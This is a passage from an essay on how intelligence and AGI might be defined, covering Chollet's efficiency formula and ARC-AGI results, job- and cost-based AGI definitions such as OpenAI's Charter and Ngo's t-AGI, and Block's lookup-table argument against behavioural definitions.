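The formula lowers a system's score for needing more data or prior knowledge, but not for needing more computation. Chollet mentions several factors that other researchers could add, including the computation used in learning, the computation used to run the finished skill program, time, energy and risk. He left them out because he thought information efficiency was the most useful goal for AI researchers in 2019, and he expected the other factors to matter in specialised applications. He doesn't argue that computation is irrelevant to intelligence.

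Because of this omission, Hour and Millennium get the same score if they began with the same knowledge and learned from the same examples. It makes no difference that Millennium takes a thousand years over each answer. Table scores zero because it started with every solution and had nothing left to work out. A learner that sees three examples and then tries every possible program until one fits them also scores as well as one that finds the answer at once. Chollet's definition therefore includes a resource limit, but that limit does not rule out brute force.

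### Puzzles with three examples

Chollet published the paper with a set of 1,000 puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of small coloured grids, with an input and an output in each pair. The solver has to work out the rule that turns inputs into outputs, then draw the output for a new input with every cell correct.

In one puzzle, the input contains part of a diagonal line and a red obstacle. In the output, the line continues until it hits the obstacle and bounces off. The solver needs the ideas of a line, an object and a collision, but doesn't need language or schooling. Chollet tried to make the puzzles require only "core knowledge", the assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and geometry that developmental psychologists think people have from birth or soon after. Every puzzle is unique, and he kept 200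 of them private, so that neither the solver nor its developers could prepare.

The test only roughly implements the formula. It limits experience by giving every test-taker the same few examples, and counts the puzzles solved. Chollet acknowledged that he had not measured how much generalisation the puzzles required, or shown that success on them predicted success at anything else.

The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that now runs the tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the winner of the first contest in 2020 solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by brute force, searching through combinations of hand-written operations. ARC-AGI-2, which followed in March 2025, kept the format but required several steps of reasoning. People spend about 300 seconds on each of its puzzles, compared with about 30 on each puzzle in the first set.

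*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each puzzle in the second set was solved by at least two members of the public. But *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the tests, puts the average test-taker's score at 60 per cent.

### What a correct answer costs

For five years, AI systems did badly on ARC-AGI-1. Then, in December 2024, ARC Prize tested o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, at two levels of spending. In the cheaper run, o3 made six attempts at each of 100 private puzzles and scored 75.7 per cent for $2,680, or about $27 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). In the more expensive run, it made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, used 172 times as much computation and scored 87.5 per cent, a gain of about five percentage points for each tenfold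 increase in computation.

Prices then fell fast. The figures below come from Vahdati and colleagues, except for the cheaper o3 run and the two lowest scores on ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize published:

| Test | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, 6 attempts (2024) | 75.7% | $27 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, 1,024 attempts (2024) | 87.5% | $4,500 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
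| ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC, 2025 contest winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |

The cost of scoring around 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 fell from thousands of dollars a puzzle to less than two dollars in little more than a year. Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the drop between o3 and GPT-5.2 Pro to running fewer attempts in parallel. Chollet's formula would not reflect any of this. If developers made a model cheaper to run by training it on more puzzles, its score on the formula could even fall.

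The survey describes the field as of February 2026, and later results have made several of its conclusions out of date. Vahdati and colleagues found that every kind of system did two to three times worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and took this as a sign of fundamental limits in combining rules. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

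They also suspected that high scores on ARC-AGI-2 came from heavy spending, because the best contest entry, which had to run on limited hardware, reached only 24 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the top entry in the 2026 contest scored 91.25 per cent and that three other teams passed 85. All the winning entries can run offline.

### Counting moves

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win. One game, tu93, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to discover all of this by trying things.

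For each level, the score compares the player's moves with those of people seeing the game for the first time. If a typical successful person needs $h$ moves and the AI system needs $a$, the system earns

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap on the credit for beating the human figure. Taking twice as many moves as a person earns 25 per cent, and taking ten times as many would earn 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. To save money, the foundation stops a system that has used five times the human number of moves, by which point it could have earned at most 4 per cent for the level.

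Chollet suggested something like this in 2019, when he wrote that a better test would measure how much feedback a solver needs before it answers correctly. Each move in an unfamiliar game is a unit of experience, so ARC-AGI-3 measures $E$ far more directly than the earlier puzzles did.

The foundation says it chose moves as a single stand-in for data, time, computation and risk. Moves represent data well and risk fairly well, but they represent computation poorly, because reasoning between moves isn't counted. A system can simulate a million routes through the maze and then take one. Legg and Hutter's formula also leaves out this computation.

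ARC Prize makes up for this by plotting each score against its cost. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that true intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources", which goes further than Chollet's formula. The public contest also limits computing power and time. Entries have nine hours to run offline on one graphics processor, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). The 2026 winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 per cent.

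### The same model with two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, the best commercial model scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent in the spring. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent in July. The low score puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics.

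Part of the explanation was the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. OpenAI built one that kept the reasoning and condensed older material when the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled. ARC Prize replied that it used the same setup for every company to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

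ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. On the adapted one, which ARC Prize calls a "Provider Adapter", it can use its maker's own tools for managing memory. The difference was huge for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the total bill at each level of reasoning, including these:

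| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Later models show the same gap. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on the adapted setup in November and 70.3 per cent on the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, and ARC Prize lists it at 97.72 per cent, presumably with an adapter. Both standard scores appear in November posts by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

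The harness controls what a model can remember, so in effect it sets part of the resource budget. The standard setup makes models from different companies easier to compare, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should cope with it. But the people who set the human baseline didn't forget their reasoning after each move, so the adapted setup seems fairer for comparing a model with a person.

The foundation is more suspicious of harnesses that people build by hand for particular games. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0 to 97.1 per cent, but left its score on another game at 0. In Chollet's terms, the builders had supplied prior knowledge.

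The costs in the table also differ from the o3 pattern, in which better results cost more. On the adapted setup, the total cost fell with each increase in reasoning, probably because more reasoning helps the model work out the game sooner and finish in fewer moves, each of which costs money. A tight limit on reasoning per move would have raised the total cost.

### As efficiently as a person, by one measure

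ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By ARC Prize's count of moves, GPT-6 Astra met the efficiency requirement on these games. On the adapted setup with maximum reasoning, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize acknowledges that people did not remain more efficient once machines could finish the games, as it had expected them to.

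In another experiment, ARC Prize let the model write and run its own programs. For tu93, the model wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then others to handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened on the screen. That looks like the kind of model-building the test was supposed to require.

People are still far cheaper than the model. The best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it. It also estimates that the brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of energy per game, though comparing a model's retail price with the brain's energy use isn't very informative. The model is as efficient as a human in moves but not in dollars, so nobody can check whether a system learns "as efficiently as a human" until the unit is specified.

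### Does training on similar puzzles count as experience?

In Chollet's formula, anything a model learned before the test is part of its starting state, so practice on similar puzzles raises $P$ and lowers $G$. The test score doesn't include this practice, because ARC Prize can count the moves a model makes in a game but not the puzzles it saw in training.

The foundation thinks this has already spoiled the first two tests. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct colours for those numbers in the ARC format. The prompt had mentioned neither the test nor its colour code, so the model had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training. Developers can also generate millions of puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The teams that won prizes in 2025 used hundreds of thousands of artificial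 examples, according to Vahdati and colleagues.

ARC-AGI-3 makes such preparation harder. Only 25 of its games are public, and the 110 private ones are deliberately different from them. Still, the best score rose from under 1 per cent to nearly 100 in about six months, and outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from better learning, better memory management or practice on similar games. The experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol shows that memory management contributed to the gain.

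The human testers also had prior experience. The foundation kept language, numbers and familiar symbols out of the games and tried to make them unlike existing games, but an adult who grew up with video games probably guesses quickly that a moving block is an enemy. The formula would count that as prior knowledge, as it would for a machine.

Chollet designed $P$ to measure only knowledge relevant to the task, so it would not count most of what a language model reads. If a model has taken in the whole internet, the parts about cookery or tax law add very little to $P$. Bach's complaint that an intelligent system shouldn't need all that text is therefore stricter than Chollet's definition. The near-perfect scores are good evidence that these models need little experience of a new game once they start playing it, but they are weak evidence about $P$, and nobody can say how the models rank on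 Chollet's scale without knowing $P$.

### From small games to general intelligence

A system that learned these games with perfect efficiency might not learn other tasks as efficiently. Chollet hoped that a program able to solve ARC at a human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this hope "highly speculative" and compared it with AI pioneer Allen Newell's belief in 1973 that work on chess would lead to general abilities.

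Some of the small systems in the survey give reason to doubt that efficient learning is enough for generality. CompressARC, for example, has only 76,000 adjustable numbers, a minute fraction of the size of a commercial model, and learns from each puzzle as it works on it. It solved between 20 and 34 per cent of ARC-AGI-1, which is remarkably efficient, but it could not draft a contract. Chollet's formula allows for this because it measures intelligence over a stated range of tasks, so a high score over a narrow range does not imply generality.

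When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's definition, Valiant raised a broader doubt about which real phenomenon it corresponds to, since people use "intelligence" for so many things. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* claims in its full title that "Perception, Not Planning" governs ARC-AGI-3, which would mean that the test partly measures how well a model sees. The foundation disagrees, arguing that models could solve some games in the same format once someone gave them the right strategy.

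ARC Prize warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and after GPT-6 Astra's result it wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its reasons are that the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite endings, unlike most of what people do. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found the result impressive but expected the model to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

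Results on other tests partly support that caution. The same model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, according to OpenAI figures collected by AGI Society. Percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable, and some of those tasks may be hard for people too. But a model can evidently learn an unfamiliar game in half the moves a person needs and still fail at a good deal of ordinary computer work.

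## Defining AGI by the cost and time of human work

Several definitions of AGI compare machines with human workers. They reflect an employer's priorities, so they depend less on how quickly a model learns a game than on whether it can do a job. Most of them don't state how much money or time a machine may use, although a worker's wage and working day could serve as limits.

### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the best-known definition of this kind, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The phrase "economically valuable" limits which tasks count but does not limit the resources a system may use. Aguilera Briones points out that the Charter uses the human worker as the standard but does not specify which occupations count, how good the work must be, how much supervision the machine may have, what it may cost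 or how long it may take.

Readers can fill some of these gaps. "Outperform" presumably implies some limit on time, because no law firm would say that Millennium, the imaginary machine that takes a thousand years over each answer, outperforms its lawyers. It is harder to say whether a machine outperforms a lawyer if its contracts are slightly better but cost ten times as much. The phrase "highly autonomous" comes closest to an explicit limit on resources, because it limits how much human help, and therefore human attention, the system can use.

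The word "most" needs a unit, and a test proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, supplies one. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes this "Economic Turing Test", which an AI agent passes for a job if it does the work and an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann prefers to speak of "transformative AI", which by his definition arrives when machines can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

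Weighting jobs by pay affects which systems pass. Imagine an economy of 100 workers, 80 of whom earn $30,000 a year and 20 of whom earn $150,000. The 20 receive $3 million of the $5.4 million total, or 56 per cent. A system that could do only their jobs would reach Mann's threshold, but one that could do only the other 80 jobs would not. The test limits what the employer pays to roughly a human wage but doesn't limit what the machine costs to run, so a system could pass if its developer were willing to run it at a loss.

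The value of work also depends on how much it costs to have a machine do it. If a program translates documents for pennies, translators' pay falls and translation becomes a smaller share of all paid work. A machine could keep lowering the price of each task it learned and never be able to do most of the work that was still valuable. Forecasters can avoid this problem by fixing the list of jobs in advance. Aguilera Briones mentions one such threshold, the ability to automate more than 90 per cent of the economic roles that existed in 2025, whether or not anyone uses the machines.

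### The Microsoft contract

OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft gave the definition legal consequences. For years, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI had achieved AGI, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). Under the 2019 terms, OpenAI apparently had the right to decide whether it had done so.

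In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had added a financial condition. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and generate returns of about $100 billion or more for early investors. The passage Willison quotes refers to systems with "the ability to generate" the profits, so OpenAI might not have had to earn the money first.

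The profit condition limits resources, because a system that costs more to run than customers will pay can't meet it. But profit also depends on factors unrelated to the system. If two companies release equally capable systems and compete until their prices barely cover their costs, neither can make $100 billion, so neither system counts as AGI. If one company then closes, the other can raise its prices, and its system may become AGI without any change to the software. Fletcher and Khan ask how anyone would decide which profits the AI had generated, and they suspect that such a threshold rewards delay and vagueness.

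In October, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The two companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI. The new terms also contained an explicit limit on computation, though not in the definition of AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to compute thresholds far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

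OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed. Two months later, they removed much of what depended on it. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would be capped in total and continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft would have a non-exclusive licence until 2032. Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, because the public documents don't explain why the companies changed the terms or whether the panel still has a role.

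### Experts with a time limit

Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, put the time limit on the human. He calls a system a *t*-AGI if it does better than the majority of experts on most cognitive tasks when each expert has time $t$. In symbols, for most tasks $x$ and most experts $h$,

$$q_A(x) > q_h(x, t)$$

where $q_A(x)$ is the quality of the system's work and $q_h(x,t)$ is the quality of what the expert produces in time $t$. The time appears only on the human side. In the discussion below his post, Ngo confirmed that he was comparing what an AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited amount.

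A one-minute AGI has to beat experts at tasks such as answering questions about a short passage, looking up a fact, justifying an opinion or blurring an image with editing software. An expert can't learn much in a minute, so she has to rely mainly on what she already knows.

A one-day AGI has to write insightful essays, negotiate business deals, develop apps, run scientific experiments and review papers. It must also become proficient at unfamiliar games and software. It has to do better than a person who has a day to work, which is enough time to find out what she doesn't know, notice that an approach is failing and start again.

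A one-month AGI has to carry out plans such as founding a start-up, supervise large projects, write an operating system, become proficient in a new field and make scientific discoveries. Nobody can fully specify jobs like these at the outset, so the system has to keep deciding what to do next and remember why it made its earlier decisions. Ngo thinks a one-year AGI would need to beat people at basically everything, because people can almost always divide longer projects into parts.

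The standard rises with $t$ even when the task stays the same. An expert with one minute to summarise a long novel can read only a small part of it, but with a month she can read it several times and trace its themes. Ngo expected AI systems to write passable summaries of books well before they could beat an expert who had a month.

A one-month AGI should also be a one-minute AGI on the same tasks, because the machine has no deadline and an expert's work rarely gets worse with more time. This would not follow if the machine had the same time limit as the expert. A system that deliberated for an hour before answering anything might beat experts who had a month but lose to experts who had a minute.

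Ngo expects longer tasks to be harder for machines for several reasons. Staying coherent over time is difficult even for people. The longer a model works, the less its situation resembles anything in its training. Training on long tasks also takes more computation and time, so developers can collect fewer examples. The evaluation group METR later developed a related measure, the length of task that a system can complete.

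He deliberately left out the machine's computation. He suggests that the principled approach might be to ask what fraction of the world's computing power a system needs, but he expects that a system able to do a task at all will almost always need a negligible fraction. Even if he is right, a negligible fraction can still be expensive. o3's more expensive run on the ARC puzzles used a tiny share of the world's computing power but cost about $4,500 a puzzle, far more than anyone would pay a person for a few minutes' work. So a *t*-AGI could exist for some time before it replaced anybody, though the price of such results has since fallen rapidly, which suggests that the delay may be short.

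Ngo adds a second number for superhuman systems, the size of the human group. A $(t, n)$-AGI beats any group of $n$ people who work together for time $t$, and he typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (one year, eight billion)-AGI. Genewein and colleagues similarly compare a superintelligence with a large team of experts, but they also give the machine a deadline.

### Definitions that grade ability alone

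Other researchers use people as the standard but leave out what the machine costs. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) grades systems on performance, or how they compare with people at a given task, and generality, or the range of tasks on which they reach a given standard. The performance levels, from lowest to highest, are Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. A Competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and a Virtuoso system at least as well as the 99th percentile. The paper's definitions of performance and generality don't include speed or price.

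One of Morris and colleagues' principles, as listed by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and tests, explains this principle by pointing out that legal, ethical and safety concerns, which aren't technical obstacles, can keep a capable system out of use. Morris and colleagues do want the test tasks to have real-world value, which may be social or artistic as well as economic. Economic value therefore affects their choice of tasks but doesn't limit how much a system may spend on them.

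Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the standard for AGI at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which a system has to equal or surpass. They took their categories from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up from a century of human ability tests. Each of ten abilities contributes up to 10 per cent of a total score, and a system needs 100 per cent to be an AGI:

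| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly useful for showing how the definition works. Speed has its own row, which covers simple tasks such as reading, writing, reacting to a signal and moving a pointer. A system that was perfect at everything else but very slow would score about 90 per cent and would not count as an AGI. Hour, the imaginary machine that takes an hour over each answer, would fail if it was equally slow at these simple tasks. But a machine that did them instantly would get full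 marks for speed even if it took a year to draft a contract and cost a million dollars an hour to run.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they are defining "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and that their score doesn't directly predict automation. They also want to know whether a system has each ability, not just whether it can compensate for lacking one. A model that looks up every date with a search engine would presumably earn little credit for memory, even though an employer might not care how it found the dates.

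In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper from March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues also divide cognition into ten abilities, but speed isn't one of them. They accept that speed is partly cognitive, since it depends on how a system approaches a problem, but it also depends on hardware and network connections. They therefore want evaluators to measure it separately for every ability. As examples of why speed matters, they note that a self-driving car has to recognise a hazard in time, and that a system that books a flight in a minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

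For each ability, the paper proposes reporting the percentage of people the system outperforms. The comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. This is a lower standard than Morris and colleagues' skilled adults or Ngo's experts, so a system could outperform most of the sample at legal reasoning and still do worse than every lawyer. The paper doesn't set a price limit. Legg is one of its authors, and its separate treatment of speed fits his 2007 view with Hutter that a definition of intelligence doesn't need to limit resources.

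Burnell and colleagues would evaluate a whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the model from everything around it. They admit that this is rather like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Tool use can also spoil a test, since a system that searches the internet for historical facts isn't showing that it remembers them. At the very least, they say, the people in the comparison must have the same tools as the machine. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to create good tests for several abilities that still lacked them, including learning and attention.

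The definitions differ in whose time they limit and whether they limit money:

| Definition | Human's time | Machine's time | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft contract, as reported | Not stated | Not stated | Limited indirectly, through profit |
| Ngo's *t*-AGI | $t$ | No limit | No limit |
| Morris and colleagues | Not part of the scale | Not part of the scale | Not part of the scale |
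| Hendrycks and colleagues | Set by speed tests | Limited on simple tasks | No limit |
| Burnell and colleagues | Recorded for comparison | Recorded separately | No limit |

### The argument over a cost clause

The best argument for including cost is that most people who ask when AGI will arrive want to know how it will affect society. Much of that effect depends on whether machines can replace or outnumber human workers. Suppose a system can do any office job as well as a person. If it costs $10,000 per hour of work, a company spending a billion dollars a year gets the equivalent of 50 full-time employees, each working 2,000 hours a year. At one dollar an hour, the same budget buys the equivalent of 500,000. The system is equally capable in both cases, but only at the lower price would it worry a trade union or transform a research laboratory.

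Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, separates ability from cost in an economic model. Let $A$ be the capability of AI systems. The share of work they could technically do is $q(A) = 1 - e^{-\beta A}$, which rises towards 1. The cost of replacing a unit of labour is $m(A) = m_0 e^{-\gamma A}$, which falls towards zero. Companies have a reason to switch faster once $m(A)$ falls to the wage, $w$. Combining the two equations gives the share of work that machines could already do at that point:

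$$q = 1 - \left(\frac{w}{m_0}\right)^{\beta/\gamma}$$

If replacing a worker initially costs 20 times the wage, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, machines can do 95 per cent of the work before they are cheap enough to use. If $\beta$ is a third of $\gamma$, the figure is 63 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the model unrealistically gives every task the same cost, but the example shows how an announcement of AGI based on ability could come long before any large effect on jobs. Song also assumes that only human labour creates new value, but this calculation doesn't depend on that.

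Aguilera Briones replies that economic value isn't a cognitive property. A machine can displace workers because it is cheap and runs on a large scale, without matching how they think. Self-service checkouts displace cashiers this way. A machine can also match human thinking in areas where nobody is paid, such as consoling a friend. A definition based on market effects therefore combines ability with the economics of deployment. Aguilera Briones thinks such a definition may suit a forecast about jobs but shouldn't be presented as a direct measure of cognition.

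The reply works well against definitions that use profit or actual adoption, but it also exposes a problem with using wages. A system that costs $8 for an hour's work is cheaper than employees who earn $30 an hour in one country and more expensive than employees who earn $3 in another. If a definition required the system to cost less than local workers, it would be an AGI only in the first country. It could stop being one there if a recession lowered wages or the price of electricity rose.

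The objection that a definition mixes ability with economics is weaker against limits on time or computation. The number of steps a machine needs to draft a contract doesn't depend on what lawyers earn or whether anyone employs the machine. Someone who thinks intelligence is purely a matter of what a system can eventually do will still want to leave that number out, but for a different reason. The objection applies in part to limits on money, since a price in dollars reflects both the amount of computation and the market for it. An evaluator can avoid this problem by reporting a system's level of ability together with the time and computation it used, and leaving employers to decide whether it is worth the price.

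### What to charge to each side

Any comparison of costs also needs a rule about which costs to include. An employer would normally compare a worker's pay with the price of running a model, but that leaves out the cost of educating the worker and training the model. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training a model that then costs $2 a task to run. The full cost per task is $1,002 if customers use the model for a million tasks, but $3 if they use it for a billion. Calculating the full cost per task therefore requires knowing how many tasks the model will do.

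People need training too. If a lawyer's education costs $200,000 and she works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years, it adds $2.50 to the cost of each hour. But every lawyer has to be educated separately. Educating a million more lawyers would cost another $200 billion, while running a million more copies of a trained model would require more chips but no more training. Leaving out the cost of training therefore makes a machine that few people use look cheaper than it is. Dividing that cost evenly across all of a machine's use makes a popular one look very cheap, which reflects a real advantage over people.

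The costs of education and training are easy to count twice. A lawyer's salary partly repays her education, and a developer tries to recover the cost of training through the price of its model, so comparing the salary with the price already includes some of both costs. But the price may be too low to cover the developer's costs. The Decoder noted in its report on the Microsoft contract that OpenAI was operating at a loss and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

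The cost of a machine's work should include the time people spend supervising it. Suppose an attempt costs $2, a person spends $10 worth of time checking it, and half the attempts are good enough. Each usable result then costs $24 on average. A fair comparison also includes the cost of managing a human worker.

Prior knowledge is harder to account for. One commenter on Ngo's post observed that the physicist Edward Witten could answer string theory questions in one second that no AI of 2023 could answer, because he had spent years developing his intuitions. It is debatable whether that is a one-second task. The commenter suggested limiting the expert to things that people have written many times on the internet. Ngo thought that choosing questions to suit one expert's private research made the comparison unfair. If the task was to do the research from scratch, he said, the framework already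 counted it as a month's work or more. Another commenter objected that learning a profession, such as surgery, can take much longer than a year, so even a one-year AGI might be unable to learn a new one.

Evolution is the largest item that could be counted in the time and resources behind human work. A newborn's brain has a structure that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, while a model's training usually starts from random numbers. Training arguably has to replace evolution as well as schooling, so comparing it with schooling alone seems unfair to the model. But the model also benefits from evolution, because people wrote the text it learns from and designed its software. If evolution is counted for people, at least part of it would have to be counted for the model too.

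Leaving evolution out is reasonable for most purposes. It doesn't have to be repeated, and it makes no difference to an employer choosing between a lawyer and a program. It matters more to a researcher like Chollet, who wants to know how efficiently each of them learns, because whatever a child inherits counts as prior knowledge. The researcher would also have to count a model's training data, which the employer can ignore. A machine could therefore be cheaper to employ than a person and still be a much less efficient learner.

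## Does a giant lookup table count as intelligent?

Table is an imaginary machine that looks up each answer in a list somebody wrote beforehand. Its answers are immediate and as good as a professional's, so an employer would have no reason to reject it. Many people would still hesitate to call it intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) turned that hesitation into the best-known argument against behavioural definitions.

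### Block's argument

Block was asking whether a machine thinks or reasons at all, not whether it is cleverer than another machine. He began by making the behavioural definition as strong as he could. Turing's test relies on a human judge, and judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father". It was so convincing that his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Block therefore left out the judge and considered the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, including ones nobody actually makes.

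In Block's counterexample, the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, because a keyboard has a limited number of characters and a person can type only so many of them in an hour. In some of these conversations, everything one party says is sensible. A huge team of programmers could in principle list those conversations, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at each point, and a simple machine could store the list. When the interrogator types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the interrogator's second remark, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far and types the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

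This machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, so the definition counts it as intelligent. But it only matches and copies text. Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on its capacity to behave sensibly. A longer list would cover a longer test, and a robot whose senses distinguish only a finite number of inputs could run on a list too.

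Most of this is counting, but the claim that the machine is unintelligent is a judgement, which Block supports with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His play looks brilliant, but it isn't evidence that he is brilliant. The story shows that the ordinary concept of intelligence allows for misleading performances. Block says the basic problem is that the machine does so little with each question, not that it copies. It would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced the list, with no programmers involved. He admits he can't say much about what richer processing would consist of, but points out that anyone can reject a definition of life that includes paper clips without having a better one.

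### How big the table would be

Ordinary English carries about one bit of information per character, according to an estimate by the mathematician Claude Shannon that the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) uses in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. In other words, the next character is on average about as uncertain as the toss of a coin, given everything before it. Suppose the interrogator types 10,000 characters during the test, or about 2,000 words. The number of things the interrogator might plausibly type is then about

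$$2^{10{,}000} \approx 10^{3{,}010}$$

and the table needs an entry for each. Aunt Bertha's side of the conversation adds no further possibilities, because the table needs only one reply to each remark.

The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. If every atom could hold one entry, the atoms would run out after about 266 characters, or 53 words, and each further character would double the size of the table.

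Other assumptions give very different totals, though no one could build even the smallest of these tables. Block supposed that $10^{15}$ 20-word sentences make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives $10^{1,500}$ conversations. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) let the interrogator type up to 500 characters a turn, with only loose restrictions on what made sense. He counted about $10^{367}$ possible remarks per turn, which brings the total past $10^{17,000}$ over fifty turns.

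The same arithmetic applies to real AI systems. A language model with a trillion adjustable numbers, each stored in 16 bits, takes up $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits. A table of that size with one bit per entry would run out after the interrogator had typed about 44 characters. So a model that can talk sensibly about anything for an hour is not Block's machine, though it may have memorised the answers to particular test questions.

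### Why impossibility may not matter

Block raised the objection about size himself and replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If someone defines a square as a figure with four equal sides, a rhombus shows that the definition is wrong, even if nobody has ever drawn one.

Block also suggested that the table might be physically possible after all, if matter in some part of the universe were infinitely divisible. Shieber answers that physicists now think the surface area of a region of space limits how much information it can hold, however finely its matter divides. This rules out Block's suggestion but does not affect his main reply.

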